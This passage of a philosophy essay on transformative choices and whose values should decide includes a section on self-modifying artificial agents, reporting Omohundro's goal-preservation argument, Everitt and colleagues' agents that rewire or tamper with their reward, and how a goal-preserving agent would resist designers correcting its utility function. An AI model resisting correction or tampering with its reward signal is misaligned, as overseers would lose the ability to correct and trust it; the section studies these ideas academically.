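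Statistics about other people often fail this test. About 0.7 per cent of living people will die in the next year, so a stranger who meets Pettigrew might have a credence of 0.007 that he will die in that time. But she can see that he is a man, and she may know that he is 35, and the death rates for men and for 35-year-olds may be quite different from the overall rate. Unless she can rule this out, Moss says, she does not know that his chance of dying is 0.7 per cent. Likewise, Dana cannot rule out that women who love their work, or who have her kind of family, value parenthood quite differently from parents in general. For Moss this matters because so much is at stake, whereas someone deciding whether to put Vegemite on her toast can rely on crude statistics.

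Suppose Dana loves looking after her niece. She suspects, but does not know, that people who enjoyed other people's children before having their own are happier as parents. The table uses Pettigrew's figures for parents in general and invented figures for this happier group. The last row gives the credences Dana would have if she thought her own prospects were equally likely to match either of the other rows.

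| | Credence in −12 | Credence in 3 | Credence in 10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents in general | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| The happier group | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Half and half | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

If Dana cannot rule out either of the first two rows, Moss would have her decide using both at once. Decision theorists disagree about how to do this. A liberal rule permits any act that has the highest expected utility on at least one row, so Dana may have a child or stay childless. A conservative rule permits an act only if it has the highest expected utility on both, so she may do neither. The conservative rule therefore leads to something like Paul's conclusion without relying on claims about imagination.

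Pettigrew agrees that Dana should not copy her credences from a single statistic, but he thinks Moss has misdescribed what is wrong with doing so. Suppose he sees Craig in the supermarket and believes it is Craig, though he knows that Craig has an identical twin he cannot tell apart from him. His belief is not knowledge, and it is not even justified. The same is true of a credence that someone takes straight from a survey when she knows that people like her may differ.

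This looks like a stronger objection to fine-graining than Moss's own, since almost everyone agrees that credences should be justified. Pettigrew responds by including the doubt in the calculation. In his example, a moderately anxious prospective parent thinks that anxious parents value parenthood differently, but she doesn't know exactly how. She can assign credences to the different ways the figures for anxious parents might look, and combine them. Dana does the same in the last row of the table, where she gives each possibility some weight without ruling any out.

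Moss could reply that the combined credences may be justified but still aren't knowledge, because some feature of Dana that she has never considered may affect how she would take to motherhood. Pettigrew thinks this standard is too high. It would mean that, when the stakes are high, hardly anybody could know that it is at least 50 per cent likely to rain in the next ten minutes, because hardly anybody knows all the causes of rain. He also rejects knowledge as an ideal to aim at. Someone with a justified belief that rain is at least 50 per cent likely could get evidence that turned this belief into knowledge, or evidence that justified a belief that rain was at least 90 per cent likely without giving her knowledge. The second kind of evidence seems at least as good for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

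Even if Moss is right, her argument supports the view that transformation is ordinary uncertainty. Pettigrew describes a doctor choosing a treatment that cured the illness in 98 per cent of trial cases and made patients severely worse in the rest. The doctor cannot rule out that people like her patient respond differently, so on Moss's view the doctor does not know that the chance of a cure is 98 per cent. Dana would be in the same position, and her problem would not be specific to new experiences or to choosing for oneself.

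Dana's half-and-half credence is still uncomfortable, because she has almost no evidence for it and it reverses the answer based on the survey. Having a child comes out ahead if her credence that she belongs with the happier parents is above about 0.22, and two sensible people with her evidence could easily end up on opposite sides of that line. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa compare such evidence to a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? Some philosophers, though not Elga, think the right response is a range of credences, sometimes called a "mushy" credence.

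Pettigrew accepts that Dana's evidence may justify several different sets of credences. Once she has adopted one, expected utility theory requires her to act on it, but nothing requires her to adopt that one rather than another. In practice this allows her the same choices as Moss's view combined with the liberal rule. So on this reply, if her evidence is as thin as it looks, having a child and staying childless could both be rational, whereas Paul had argued that neither was in terms of expected value.

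### Whether the known values are enough

Dana could avoid much of this if she could base her decision on what she already knows. Bykvist argues that choices like hers involve many values that have nothing to do with what parenthood feels like. A child may have a happy and loving relationship with her and start a new branch of the family. Some people argue that having another child adds more carbon to the atmosphere than any other choice a person makes, because the child may have generations of descendants. According to Villiger, Antti Kauppinen goes further and thinks that subjective value is irrelevant to major life choices. In his view, people should look for something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments.

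In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, Bykvist and Stefánsson argue that Paul's problem arises only for the texture fetishist, who cares above all about exactly what it feels like to live through an outcome. Other people can collect evidence about most of what matters to them. Paul's solution does not help the texture fetishist, since wanting to discover a texture does not show whether it will be good.

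Villiger defends Paul on this point. In work published in 2023, he argues that the unknown subjective value of an outcome can always swamp everything that a person is able to assess. In the earlier example, Dana's known reasons came to −5 and the unknown x lay anywhere from −100 to 100. Someone who uses fine-graining would say that the size of the range does not matter by itself, only the expected value of x. If x is equally likely to be −100 or 100, its expected value is 0, and the known −5 settles the question against having a child. But suppose Dana's credence in 100 is 0.53 instead of 0.5:

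Expected value of having a child = −5 + 0.53 × 100 + 0.47 × (−100) = −5 + 6 = 1

Now she should have a child. A change of three percentage points has reversed the decision, and nobody has good enough evidence about motherhood to tell 0.5 from 0.53. So if the range is this wide, Villiger is right that we cannot rely on the known values. Bykvist and Stefánsson can reply that the range is much narrower for most people, because they can already assess most of what they care about. The disagreement is largely about how much people care about the feel of their lives, and the answer may well differ from person to person.

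Villiger thinks Dana's desires can help her choose rationally. Suppose that the new kinds of life she has strongly wanted in the past, such as living abroad, have usually turned out well for her, and that parents' testimony suggests the same about having a child. Then, if she wants a child, she can infer that the expected value of x is positive, even though she has no idea how large it is. If the known value of having a child is at least as great as the total value of each alternative, she can rationally have one. Because she relies on her own desires, Villiger thinks the choice can also be authentic in Paul's sense.

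The proposal requires less of Dana than fine-graining does, since she needs to know only the sign of x and not its size, but it settles fewer cases. Suppose x is positive and staying childless is worth 0. If her known reasons come to 2, she can go ahead and have a child. If they come to −5, she cannot decide by this method, because she does not know whether x is large enough to make up the difference. The method also assumes that her past desires are a good guide to an experience unlike any she has had, and whether they are depends on how well people forecast their own reactions. Finally, she needs a total value for staying childless, which may be as hard to find as the value of being a mother.

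## The view that present values should decide

Suppose Dana could fill in both rows of the earlier table. Staying childless is worth 10 to her now and having a child is worth 4, but as a mother she would value them at 2 and 12. Some philosophers see no puzzle about which row to use. Dana is choosing now, so she should choose by what she values now and stay childless. What she would value as a mother is a fact about the future that she has to predict, like the cost of childcare.

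Dana can take her later happiness into account. When she gives having a child a 4, she is scoring a whole future in which she becomes a devoted mother and is glad of it. If she cares about being glad, the 4 already reflects that. But she scores that future by her present values, not by those she would have as a mother.

Decision theorists also normally use present values to calculate expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these values typically match a person's preferences before the transformation. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs has argued that decision theory can already handle transformative choices without the additions that Pettigrew proposes. Khan (2021), in *Rational Preference in Transformative Experiences*, objects that Paul does not engage critically with traditional accounts of decision theory, and doubts that even Paul's own version produces the conflict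 she finds between rational and authentic choice. On a traditional account, if Dana prefers a childless life and her preferences are otherwise consistent, the prospect of different preferences later does not make her irrational.

### Present values about later times

The view gives silly advice if "present values" means only present tastes. Pettigrew imagines a man called Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would enjoy the trip enormously today but probably won't at ninety. He should pay if only his present tastes count. But he presumably already wants his ninety-year-old self to have a good time, so by his present values he should keep the £50.

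Pettigrew tells a related story about his brother, who hated broccoli and saw no point in learning to like it, because then he would eat it. The brother was judging future broccoli by his current taste. He wanted only pleasure from food, both then and later, so his present values gave him a reason to learn to like broccoli.

Some people want things for reasons that have little to do with how they will feel when they get them. Pettigrew's example is Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will badly want to have finished a book, but she won't much value the writing itself. Other writers have told her that once the book is finished, she will no longer care strongly about having written it. So she will never have the finished book at a time when she strongly values having it. Pettigrew thinks it would still be rational for her to start, because she would be working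 towards something she values as she works. People who work for results they will not live to see are in a similar position. Pettigrew does not think that present values should always decide, but this case supports those who do.

Sarah Moss pressed Pettigrew to answer a simpler defence of the view. According to this defence, Dana's present utilities cover everything she now cares about, including how much weight she wants to give the values she will have at other times. If she wants to give some weight to the preferences she would have as a mother, her present utilities already reflect that, and there is no further problem to solve.

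Pettigrew agrees that this is so if utilities merely represent a person's preferences, but he thinks utilities are real states of mind. He distinguishes Dana's local values, what she cares about at a particular time, from the global values she should use to make decisions, and asks how to get from the first to the second. Defenders of present values can answer that Dana's present attitudes settle this question too, so she owes her later self only as much consideration as she now wants to give. Pettigrew proposes weighing a person's different selves together, but on the present-values view Dana would make no mistake if she gave the mother's preferences no weight.

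### The Russian nobleman

Someone who decides by present values may have reason to work against the person he will become. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities, a decision he cannot reverse. Fernando wants to opt in now, but he knows that after he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. By his present values he should opt in, and the fact that he cannot change his decision later counts in the scheme's favour.

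Pettigrew relates this case to Parfit's young Russian, the socialist who asked his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if he lost his ideals. The young man will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit used the story mainly to consider whether the older man could release her from a promise she had made to the younger one.

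The young nobleman's claim that he would cease to exist is stronger than he needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chan used the same idea in 2019 to argue that Pascal's Wager, which offers an unbeliever infinite happiness for believing in God, fails as an appeal to self-interest. Faith would make the unbeliever a different person in the sense that matters, so somebody else would enjoy the happiness. But the nobleman's aim is for the peasants to have the land, not to benefit himself. If a greedy cousin were likely to take it back, he would have reason to stop the cousin. He has the same reason to stop his later self, whether or not that man is still him.

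The older man might have a good case. The document binds him equally whether he changed his mind because he learned something about farming or simply because he became comfortable.

### When it pays not to learn

Normally it is foolish to turn down free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and the proof is short. Suppose a person can choose an act now, or first learn some piece of evidence E and then choose. Let a* be the act that looks best to her without the evidence. Whatever E turns out to be, she can still choose a* after learning it, and she will choose something else only if it then has a higher expected utility. So for every possible E:

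Highest expected utility of any act, given E ≥ expected utility of a*, given E

Averaging both sides over everything E might be, weighted by her present credences, gives the expected utility of learning first on the left and the expected utility that a* has for her now on the right. Learning first is therefore at least as good as choosing now, and it is better if there is some chance that the evidence will lead her to an act she would then strictly prefer to a*.

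The proof assumes that she gives up nothing to get the information, that she will revise her credences properly when she gets it, and that she will then choose by the utility function she has now. An experience that changes her core preferences violates the last assumption.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the young Russian already owns the estate. He could divide it into separate plots for the families or hand it over as a single farm for the village to run. One of these arrangements would suit the village and is worth 8 to him, and the other is worth 2. He has no idea which is which, so:

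Value of giving the land away now = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

If he spent a year living on the estate first, he would find out which arrangement was better and could choose the one worth 8. By Good's theorem he should go. But a year in the manor house might also give him a taste for being a landowner. He would then keep the estate and merely lower the rents, which is worth 2 by his present values. Let q be his credence that this will happen. Then:

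Value of learning first = (1 − q) × 8 + q × 2 = 8 − 6q

This is greater than 5 only if q is below one half. If q is 0.3, learning first is worth 6.2, and he should go. If q is 0.6, it is worth 4.4, and he should give the land away immediately, without knowing which arrangement is better.

The legal document would help him here if, before he leaves, he used it to give a trustee the power to carry out whichever arrangement turns out to suit the village. If he then honestly reports what he learns, the peasants get the land in the better way whatever happens to his values, and he gets the full 8. If q is 0.3, the trustee is worth 1.8 to him.

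Only a change in what he ultimately wants counts towards q. If he learned that the peasants would rather have money than land, and sold the estate on their behalf, he would be serving the same aim by different means, and Good's theorem would still apply. Dana's case is harder than the nobleman's because, on Paul's account, she can find out what motherhood is like only through the experience that may alter her preferences. She also can't appoint a trustee to make her childless again if her earlier preferences would have favoured that.

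The same reasoning implies that people should avoid some books, friends and universities. The formula ignores why the later self disagrees. It treats a student whom good arguments have persuaded to care less about her family's honour the same as one whom a cult has indoctrinated, unless her present values distinguish between the two cases, as they might. Suppose the young Russian respected argument so much that he rated a change of mind brought about by it at 6 instead of 2. Learning first would then be worth 8 − 2q, which is never below 6, so he should go however likely he thought the change was. A person who decides by present values can therefore be open-minded, but only if she already values open-mindedness.

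### Agents that can rewrite their goals

Writers on artificial agents have worked out a precise version of this view, because a program might be able to change its own utility function. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals from change, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also work towards it. A program whose goal is to win at chess has reason not to turn itself into a poker program, since it would then win fewer games of chess.

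This tendency is called goal preservation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists it, along with self-preservation, among the goals that writers have proposed as "convergent", meaning useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". As *Instrumental succession* points out, he meant a disposition, which a system could have without any conscious urge.

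Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined when Omohundro's argument holds. In their model an agent acts in rounds. In each round it does something in the world and also selects the utility function it will have in the next round, which may be the one it already has. Each round has a utility between 0 and 1. Later rounds count for less, because the agent multiplies the utility of a round k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. It then picks the action with the highest expected total. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that calculate this total differently:

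| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Choices it expects its later self to make |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either of the two below |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The ones it would make if it did not change |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The ones its changed self would make |

They illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward that depends on the game. The program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that γ is 0.9, so a constant utility of u in every round adds up to u / (1 − 0.9) = 10u. Suppose also that, by its original utility function, the program averages 0.5 a round when it tries to win and would average 0.1 if it stopped trying.

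The hedonistic agent expects a score of 5 if it stays as it is and 10 if it changes, because after the change it would score every round as a 1. It therefore accepts the new utility function, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy could give it a higher score. Once it has changed, it may play any moves, and in the worst case it would care only about surviving to keep collecting a meaningless score.

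The ignorant agent values both options at 5, so it is indifferent between them. It judges the future by its original utility function but ignores how the change would affect its later choices, assuming it would keep playing just as well. It might therefore accept the new function or damage itself in some other way.

The realistic agent compares 5 with 1 and refuses, because it predicts that its changed self would play badly by its current utility function. This agent decides by its present values and correctly predicts its later conduct, as Dana should on this view. It can still accept other changes, such as ones that make its code faster. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by the original utility function.

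They call it nearly tautological that such agents perform well, since performance is measured by the original utility function. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its surroundings do not respond to the modification itself. If its owners would switch it off unless it acquired a new goal, it might serve its present goal better by acquiring the new one. The theorem also doesn't rule out a realistic agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win.

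Pettigrew considers and rejects a rule for human choices that resembles the hedonistic agent. On this rule, each moment of a life is good or bad according to what the person values at that moment. In his example, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which would suit her present values fairly well, or a police officer. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity much more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation would suit her now. The rule therefore requires her to join the police, however much her values would have to change. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to choose to change one's preferences. Probably the best argument for deciding by present values is that it avoids this problem, because adopting standards that are easier to meet does not in itself count as an improvement.

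The realistic agent would resist if its designers gave it the wrong utility function and tried to correct it. If they built it so that its utility function changed as it learned more about what they wanted, it would have reason to make itself stop learning, just as the nobleman might have reason to avoid the manor house. This second problem arises only if learning replaces the utility function. If the agent instead had the fixed goal of doing what its designers want, and was uncertain what that is, learning would only give it information, and Good's theorem would apply.

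### The timing objection

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Omohundro's argument is supposed to apply to agents with almost any final goal, so it can appeal only to means-rationality.

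One of their characters, Ronya, has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. On Monday night there was no cake for her to eat, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. So she never had the goal while failing to take the means to achieve it. Philosophers who take a "wide-scope" view of rationality would find this natural. They think that rationality forbids having a goal while refusing to take the necessary means, and that a person can comply by taking the means or by giving up the goal.

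Most people's first response is that Ronya went wrong on Monday. A discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, in which Southan answered his critics, contains a good version of this reply. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. On the timing argument, she isn't irrational if she leaves the button alone, because she paints on the first day and no longer has the goal on the second. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and must keep her goal to get it painted.

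Southan and colleagues had anticipated this and called it the delay objection. They answer that an agent normally must not deprive itself of the means it will need later, but that this rule does not apply when the means is the goal itself. Abandoning a goal cannot count as failing at it while the agent still has the goal, and afterwards the goal is no longer the agent's. The critic replies that means-irrationality is the failure to take the necessary means, and that Marian fails to take them on the first day, whatever happens on the second.

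The critic seems to be right, at least about goals like Marian's. She wants the wall to be blue. If she wanted only to avoid failing at whatever goals she had at the time, losing the goal would not be bad for her, but that is a strange thing to want. Likewise, the nobleman wants the peasants to have the land.

Another critic in the discussion suggested that Ronya should count the occasions on which she would be offered cake and not eat it. The number is zero if she keeps the goal and at least one if she abandons it. Southan replied that she would have zero failures in both cases, because after Monday refusing cake would not be a failure at *her* goal. He thinks Ronya could evaluate the future by her current goal and still conclude that failing at it would be irrelevant once she no longer had it. But if failures count only while she has the goal, and there is some chance that she would keep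 it and miss a piece of cake, then abandoning it would leave her with fewer expected failures. She would then have a reason to drop every goal she might not achieve, whereas Southan claims only that abandoning a goal is permissible.

He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he does not predict that machines will drop their goals. He also finds it plausible that an artificial agent could keep its goals for other reasons, for instance because its designers built it to care about things as people do. By contrast, Gallow applies decision theory to Omohundro's kind of argument in a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, and finds that rational agents would be biased towards preserving their desires even if those desires were chosen at random. A bias is weaker than a requirement, so Gallow's result is compatible with some agents rationally giving up a goal.

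If the timing objection succeeded, the present-values view would be more permissive, because Dana could let her devotion to her work lapse without violating means-rationality. The objection would not show that she should let it lapse, and her work would still matter to her when she had to decide whether to have the child.

### Parochial values

The argument for binding one's later self works equally well for bad values. Suppose Parfit's nobleman had instead believed in serfdom as a young man and feared that meeting the peasants would soften him. By his present values, he should avoid meeting them and sign a document that stops him from ever giving them the land. Someone who decides only by present values may lock in whatever narrow outlook she has when she chooses. Pettigrew, by contrast, treats a person's present values as one set among the several she will hold in her lifetime.

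Defenders of the view can point out that people also have preferences about their own values. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks that joking with his friends would be a waste of time. But he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that his preferences would gradually come to match hers if he spent more time with her. By his present values he should see more of Gail, although the change would lead him to do things he now thinks are a waste of time. So a person who decides by present values can approve of a change in those values beforehand, and even seek it out.

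Giang, however, wants to change his values only slightly, in a direction he already finds attractive. The young believer in serfdom has no wish to care about the peasants, and Dana does not currently want to care less about her work. A defender of the view can consistently say that the young man is rational but has bad values, and that decision theory was never meant to correct those. But a friend who thought that meeting the peasants would make him a better man could not persuade him to go by appealing to what he values now, and on this view he would have no other reason to listen.

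## The view that later, better informed values should be trusted

Some philosophers think people should trust their later, better informed values, just as they trust their later, better informed opinions about the weather. This argument treats values as a kind of opinion. Suppose a young man thinks serfdom is good but knows little about how serfs live. If his value is a kind of opinion, then by keeping away from the peasants he is avoiding evidence, like a patient who refuses a test in case the result is bad. A friend could tell him to trust the man he would be after a year in the village, because that man would know more about the question.

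### Values as opinions about what is good

Pettigrew calls people who hold this view objectivists, and names the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood as someone who defends something like it. Objectivists think that one utility function is correct, whatever anybody happens to want. Nobody knows for certain which one it is, but a person has credences about the candidates, and her own utilities are averages that depend on those credences:

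U(a and s) = Σ P(OU is the objective utility function) × OU(a and s)

Here a is an act, s is a state of the world, P gives her credences on the supposition that she does a, and the sum includes every utility function OU that might be correct, as far as she knows.

One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band, and now wants to study particle physics instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she takes two candidates seriously. On the first, a life in music is worth 10 and a life in physics 2. On the second, music is worth 4 and physics 8. As a teenager she has a credence of 0.9 in the first candidate, so:

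Utility of music = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

Utility of physics = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6

If her credence in the first candidate later falls to 0.2, music drops to 5.2 and physics rises to 6.8. Her friends would say that her values have changed. On the objectivist view, she has changed her mind about what is valuable, and the two candidate functions have not changed. People sometimes describe their own changes this way, as when new parents say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family.

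The sum resembles fine-graining, but when Dana used fine-graining, her credences were about which utility function she would end up with. An objectivist's credences are about which one is right, and Dana's later self could be wrong about that.

If values are opinions, then the question of whose values should count is a question about whose opinions should count. This isn't puzzling when the opinions are about rain. A woman deciding whether to take an umbrella uses today's credence that it will rain, which should already take account of yesterday's and tomorrow's. Objectivists hope to say the same about values.

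### The reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle he had proposed in 1984, which describes how today's credence should take account of tomorrow's. The reflection principle requires a person's present credences to equal her present expectation of her future ones. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70 per cent confident now. If she thinks it equally likely that she will be 60 or 70 per cent confident, she should now be 65 per cent confident. In general, for any proposition X and possible future credence functions P₁, P₂ and so on:

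P(X) = Σ P(Pᵢ will be my credence function) × Pᵢ(X)

Van Fraassen imagines a forecaster who says on the evening news that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50 per cent. He will update the forecast overnight, following procedures he has written in a manual. Somebody reads the manual and works out that, whatever data arrive, the morning forecast will be below 20 per cent. The evening forecast is clearly flawed, and anyone who had to use it to plan the next day could reasonably complain.

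Someone who changes her credences only by learning will obey the principle automatically. Suppose the woman with the umbrella will check a barometer tomorrow. She thinks it is equally likely to fall or hold steady, and she will be 70 per cent confident of rain if it falls and 60 per cent if it holds steady. Out of a hundred such days, it falls on 50, with rain on 35 of them, and holds steady on 50, with rain on 30. It therefore rains on 65 of the hundred days, so her credence in rain before she looks should be 65 per cent. The same arithmetic works for any evidence, provided she will respond by conditionalizing, which means adopting the credences she already had on the supposition that the evidence is true.

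It follows that a person cannot expect learning to push her opinion in a known direction. Dana ranks staying childless above having a child and expects that as a mother she would rank them the other way round. If she were certain of this, and thought that motherhood would change her ranking by teaching her what is good, she should reverse it now. Having the child would not make parenthood any more valuable, so she would already know what the experience would teach her. An objectivist who foresees a definite reversal must therefore either change her mind in advance or conclude that the change would not be pure learning.

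### Present values as the average of later ones

Pettigrew proves that under certain conditions it makes no difference whether an objectivist evaluates her options by her present opinions or by her expectation of her later ones. She must satisfy the reflection principle. She must also satisfy a principle of independence, which says that her credence in any state of the world stays the same on the supposition that a particular utility function is the correct one. Then, if V(a) is the expected utility of an act a by her present lights and Vᵢ(a) is its expected utility by the lights of a possible later self:

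V(a) = Σ P(Pᵢ will be my credence function) × Vᵢ(a)

with the credences taken, again, on the supposition that she does a. To prove this, he writes V(a) as a sum over states and candidate utility functions together, which independence allows. He then uses reflection to replace her present credence in each combination with the average of her possible later credences, and rearranges the sum. The last step assumes that the later selves satisfy independence too.

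The independence assumption can fail. One of the states in Dana's problem might be that nearly all parents come to regard parenthood as the best thing in their lives. If she treats what parents think as evidence about what is good, as an objectivist probably should, then that state and the correct utility function are not independent for her.

Pettigrew's example of Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army, makes the theorem easier to see. She has no strong feelings about it now, but she has noticed that people's values harden during their twenties. She is sure that by 30 she will either admire soldiering or disapprove of it, and she thinks the two equally likely whether or not she enlists. One candidate for the objective utility function assigns 9 to life as a soldier, and the other assigns 1. Both assign 5 to life as a civilian. At 20 she has a credence of 0.5 in each candidate,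 and at 30 she will have a credence of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. If she has come to admire soldiering, enlisting will be worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 to her.

| | Enlisting | Staying a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Effie at 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, admiring soldiering | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, disapproving of it | 1.8 | 5 |

In the last column, Pettigrew lists the value of enlisting as 1.8 and 8.2 for the two later selves. These average to 5, which is what enlisting is worth to Effie at 20. The utilities he assigns give 5 for each later self, but the average is the same. The two options therefore have equal value whether she uses her present opinions or the average of her later ones.

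Effie may still prefer to wait. If the army would take her at 30 and she lost nothing by the delay, she could enlist then if she had come to admire soldiering and stay a civilian otherwise. Waiting would be worth 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6, more than the 5 she gets by deciding now, as Good's theorem implies. The theorem failed for the nobleman because a year in the manor house might replace his values. But if Effie's values are opinions and she changes them only by learning, her later choices will also be better by her present standards.

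### When the later self knows less

The reflection principle is false as a general rule, because people can foresee changes in their opinions that have nothing to do with learning. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) collects several counterexamples. In David Christensen's, a person is about to take a drug that will make her 99 per cent confident that she can fly by flapping her arms. Under the principle, she should already be 99 per cent confident. In William Talbott's, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget tonight's dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti one night in ten, but that is no reason for him to be only 10 per cent confident now that he is eating it.

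Briggs adds a case closer to a change of values. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She is 90 per cent confident that if she goes, she will come to believe in God. She shouldn't treat her enrolment as evidence that God exists.

Briggs concludes that a person must obey the reflection principle if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. With that restriction, the principle follows from the probability axioms and a few idealizing assumptions. Few people can be certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence, but someone who is nearly certain should come close to obeying reflection.

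Van Fraassen defends the principle rather than restricting it. He thinks that a person who expects to be hypnotized or to talk in her sleep does not expect to have different *opinions* then, just as she would not if she expected to be dead. In less extreme cases, he appeals to integrity. Suppose a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons, rather than predict her future opinion as she might predict that her hair will turn grey.

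That is good advice, but making a resolution does not guarantee keeping it. The nobleman had resolved to hold on to his ideals, and he still had reason to sign the document, because he had presumably seen others with similar resolutions grow comfortable. It seems better to accept, as Briggs does, that a rational person can admit she might later be wrong in a predictable way.

Pettigrew considers a similar restriction, the weak reflection principle. It requires a person to obey reflection only when she knows that her later credences will be rational and that she will reach them from her present ones by a rational process. Fernando, who wants to leave part of his pension to charity but expects to prefer leaving it to his children once he retires, violates the original principle but may not violate the weak one. If he thinks he will come to favour his children without having learned anything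 about the relative value of charity and inheritance, he can ignore his later opinion and sign up now. He can also sign up on the present-values view, but for the objectivist it depends on why his opinion will change. If he expected to learn something about his children's needs, he would have to take that into account.

Even the weak principle has counterexamples. Fernando's partner, Franklin, can give part of his pension to health charities or to educational ones. He now prefers health, but having watched relatives' and friends' priorities change with age, he knows he will prefer education by retirement. He thinks both preferences, and the change from one to the other, are reasonable. Under the weak principle, he should switch immediately, which seems wrong. Pettigrew compares him to an analyst whose evidence permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 that the stock market will crash. If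 her credence is 0.45 and she knows it will rise to 0.46 over the next two hours without any new evidence, she has no obligation to raise it now, because her later credence, though rational, won't be better informed.

The remaining advice is to treat a later opinion as evidence and ask how reliable it is. Pettigrew borrows an example from the philosophers Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people in a room have the same evidence but different methods of reasoning. On every question, nine of them agree and are right and the tenth is wrong, but nobody can predict who the tenth will be. One of them reaches a conclusion and is therefore 90 per cent confident of it. She then asks one of the others at random, who disagrees. There was a 0.1 probability that she was the odd one out, which guarantees disagreement, and a 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 probability that she was in the majority and asked the odd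 one out. The two are equally likely, so her confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If the other person had agreed, she could have been certain. Pettigrew suggests imagining the other nine people as her own future selves. She shouldn't simply adopt the credence of whichever one she asks, even though they all reason as well as she does.

So an objectivist should act on her present opinions, adjusted for whatever she can infer from her later ones. Pettigrew thinks this is fair to her later selves, because they also want to find the truth and she has used their opinions as well as she can in looking for it. This would be unfair if values were not opinions, since a later self could complain that she had ignored what that self cared about.

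### Reflection for desires

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, states a version of the principle for desires that does not mention objective value. Desire reflection requires the desirability of X for a person now to equal her present expectation of its desirability for her later:

D₁(X) = E₁(D₂(X))

She can still foresee that her tastes will change. If she likes bananas today and knows she will like oranges tomorrow, she can plan to have an orange for tomorrow's lunch. The principle rules out now wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

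Arntzenius argues that people who break this rule can lose money for nothing. A customer has a standing order for orange juice every morning. Today she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change it back. The merchant can take both payments and still serve her the orange juice she originally ordered. Arntzenius admits that she could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but he still finds something deeply worrying in such desires. In a similar example from van Fraassen, a boy values one block as much as three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. If he trades three marbles for a block now and buys them back for nine blocks next year, he will have lost eight blocks through trades that each seemed fair to him. But van Fraassen came to distrust arguments of this kind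 as a basis for principles about opinion, because they depend on an oversimplified theory of decision.

Fernando violates desire reflection, and so does the nobleman, who would not accept that he is irrational. The same merchant could profit from the nobleman, but only if the nobleman is willing to undo his earlier choice, which the legal document is meant to prevent.

Arntzenius relies only on a weaker principle, which forbids violations that arise merely from conditionalizing on new evidence. To support it, he imagines a friend who starts with the same credences and utilities as the person choosing, then learns something he may not pass on, though he may say what to do. It would be foolish to ignore his advice, and a later self who differs only in having more information is in the friend's position. The argument is convincing, but it requires the friend to share the chooser's utilities.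 If his utilities had changed too, she could not tell whether his advice came from what he had learned or from what he now wanted. The weaker principle therefore doesn't settle whether Dana should trust her later values, unless her change of values would itself be a kind of learning, as objectivists believe.

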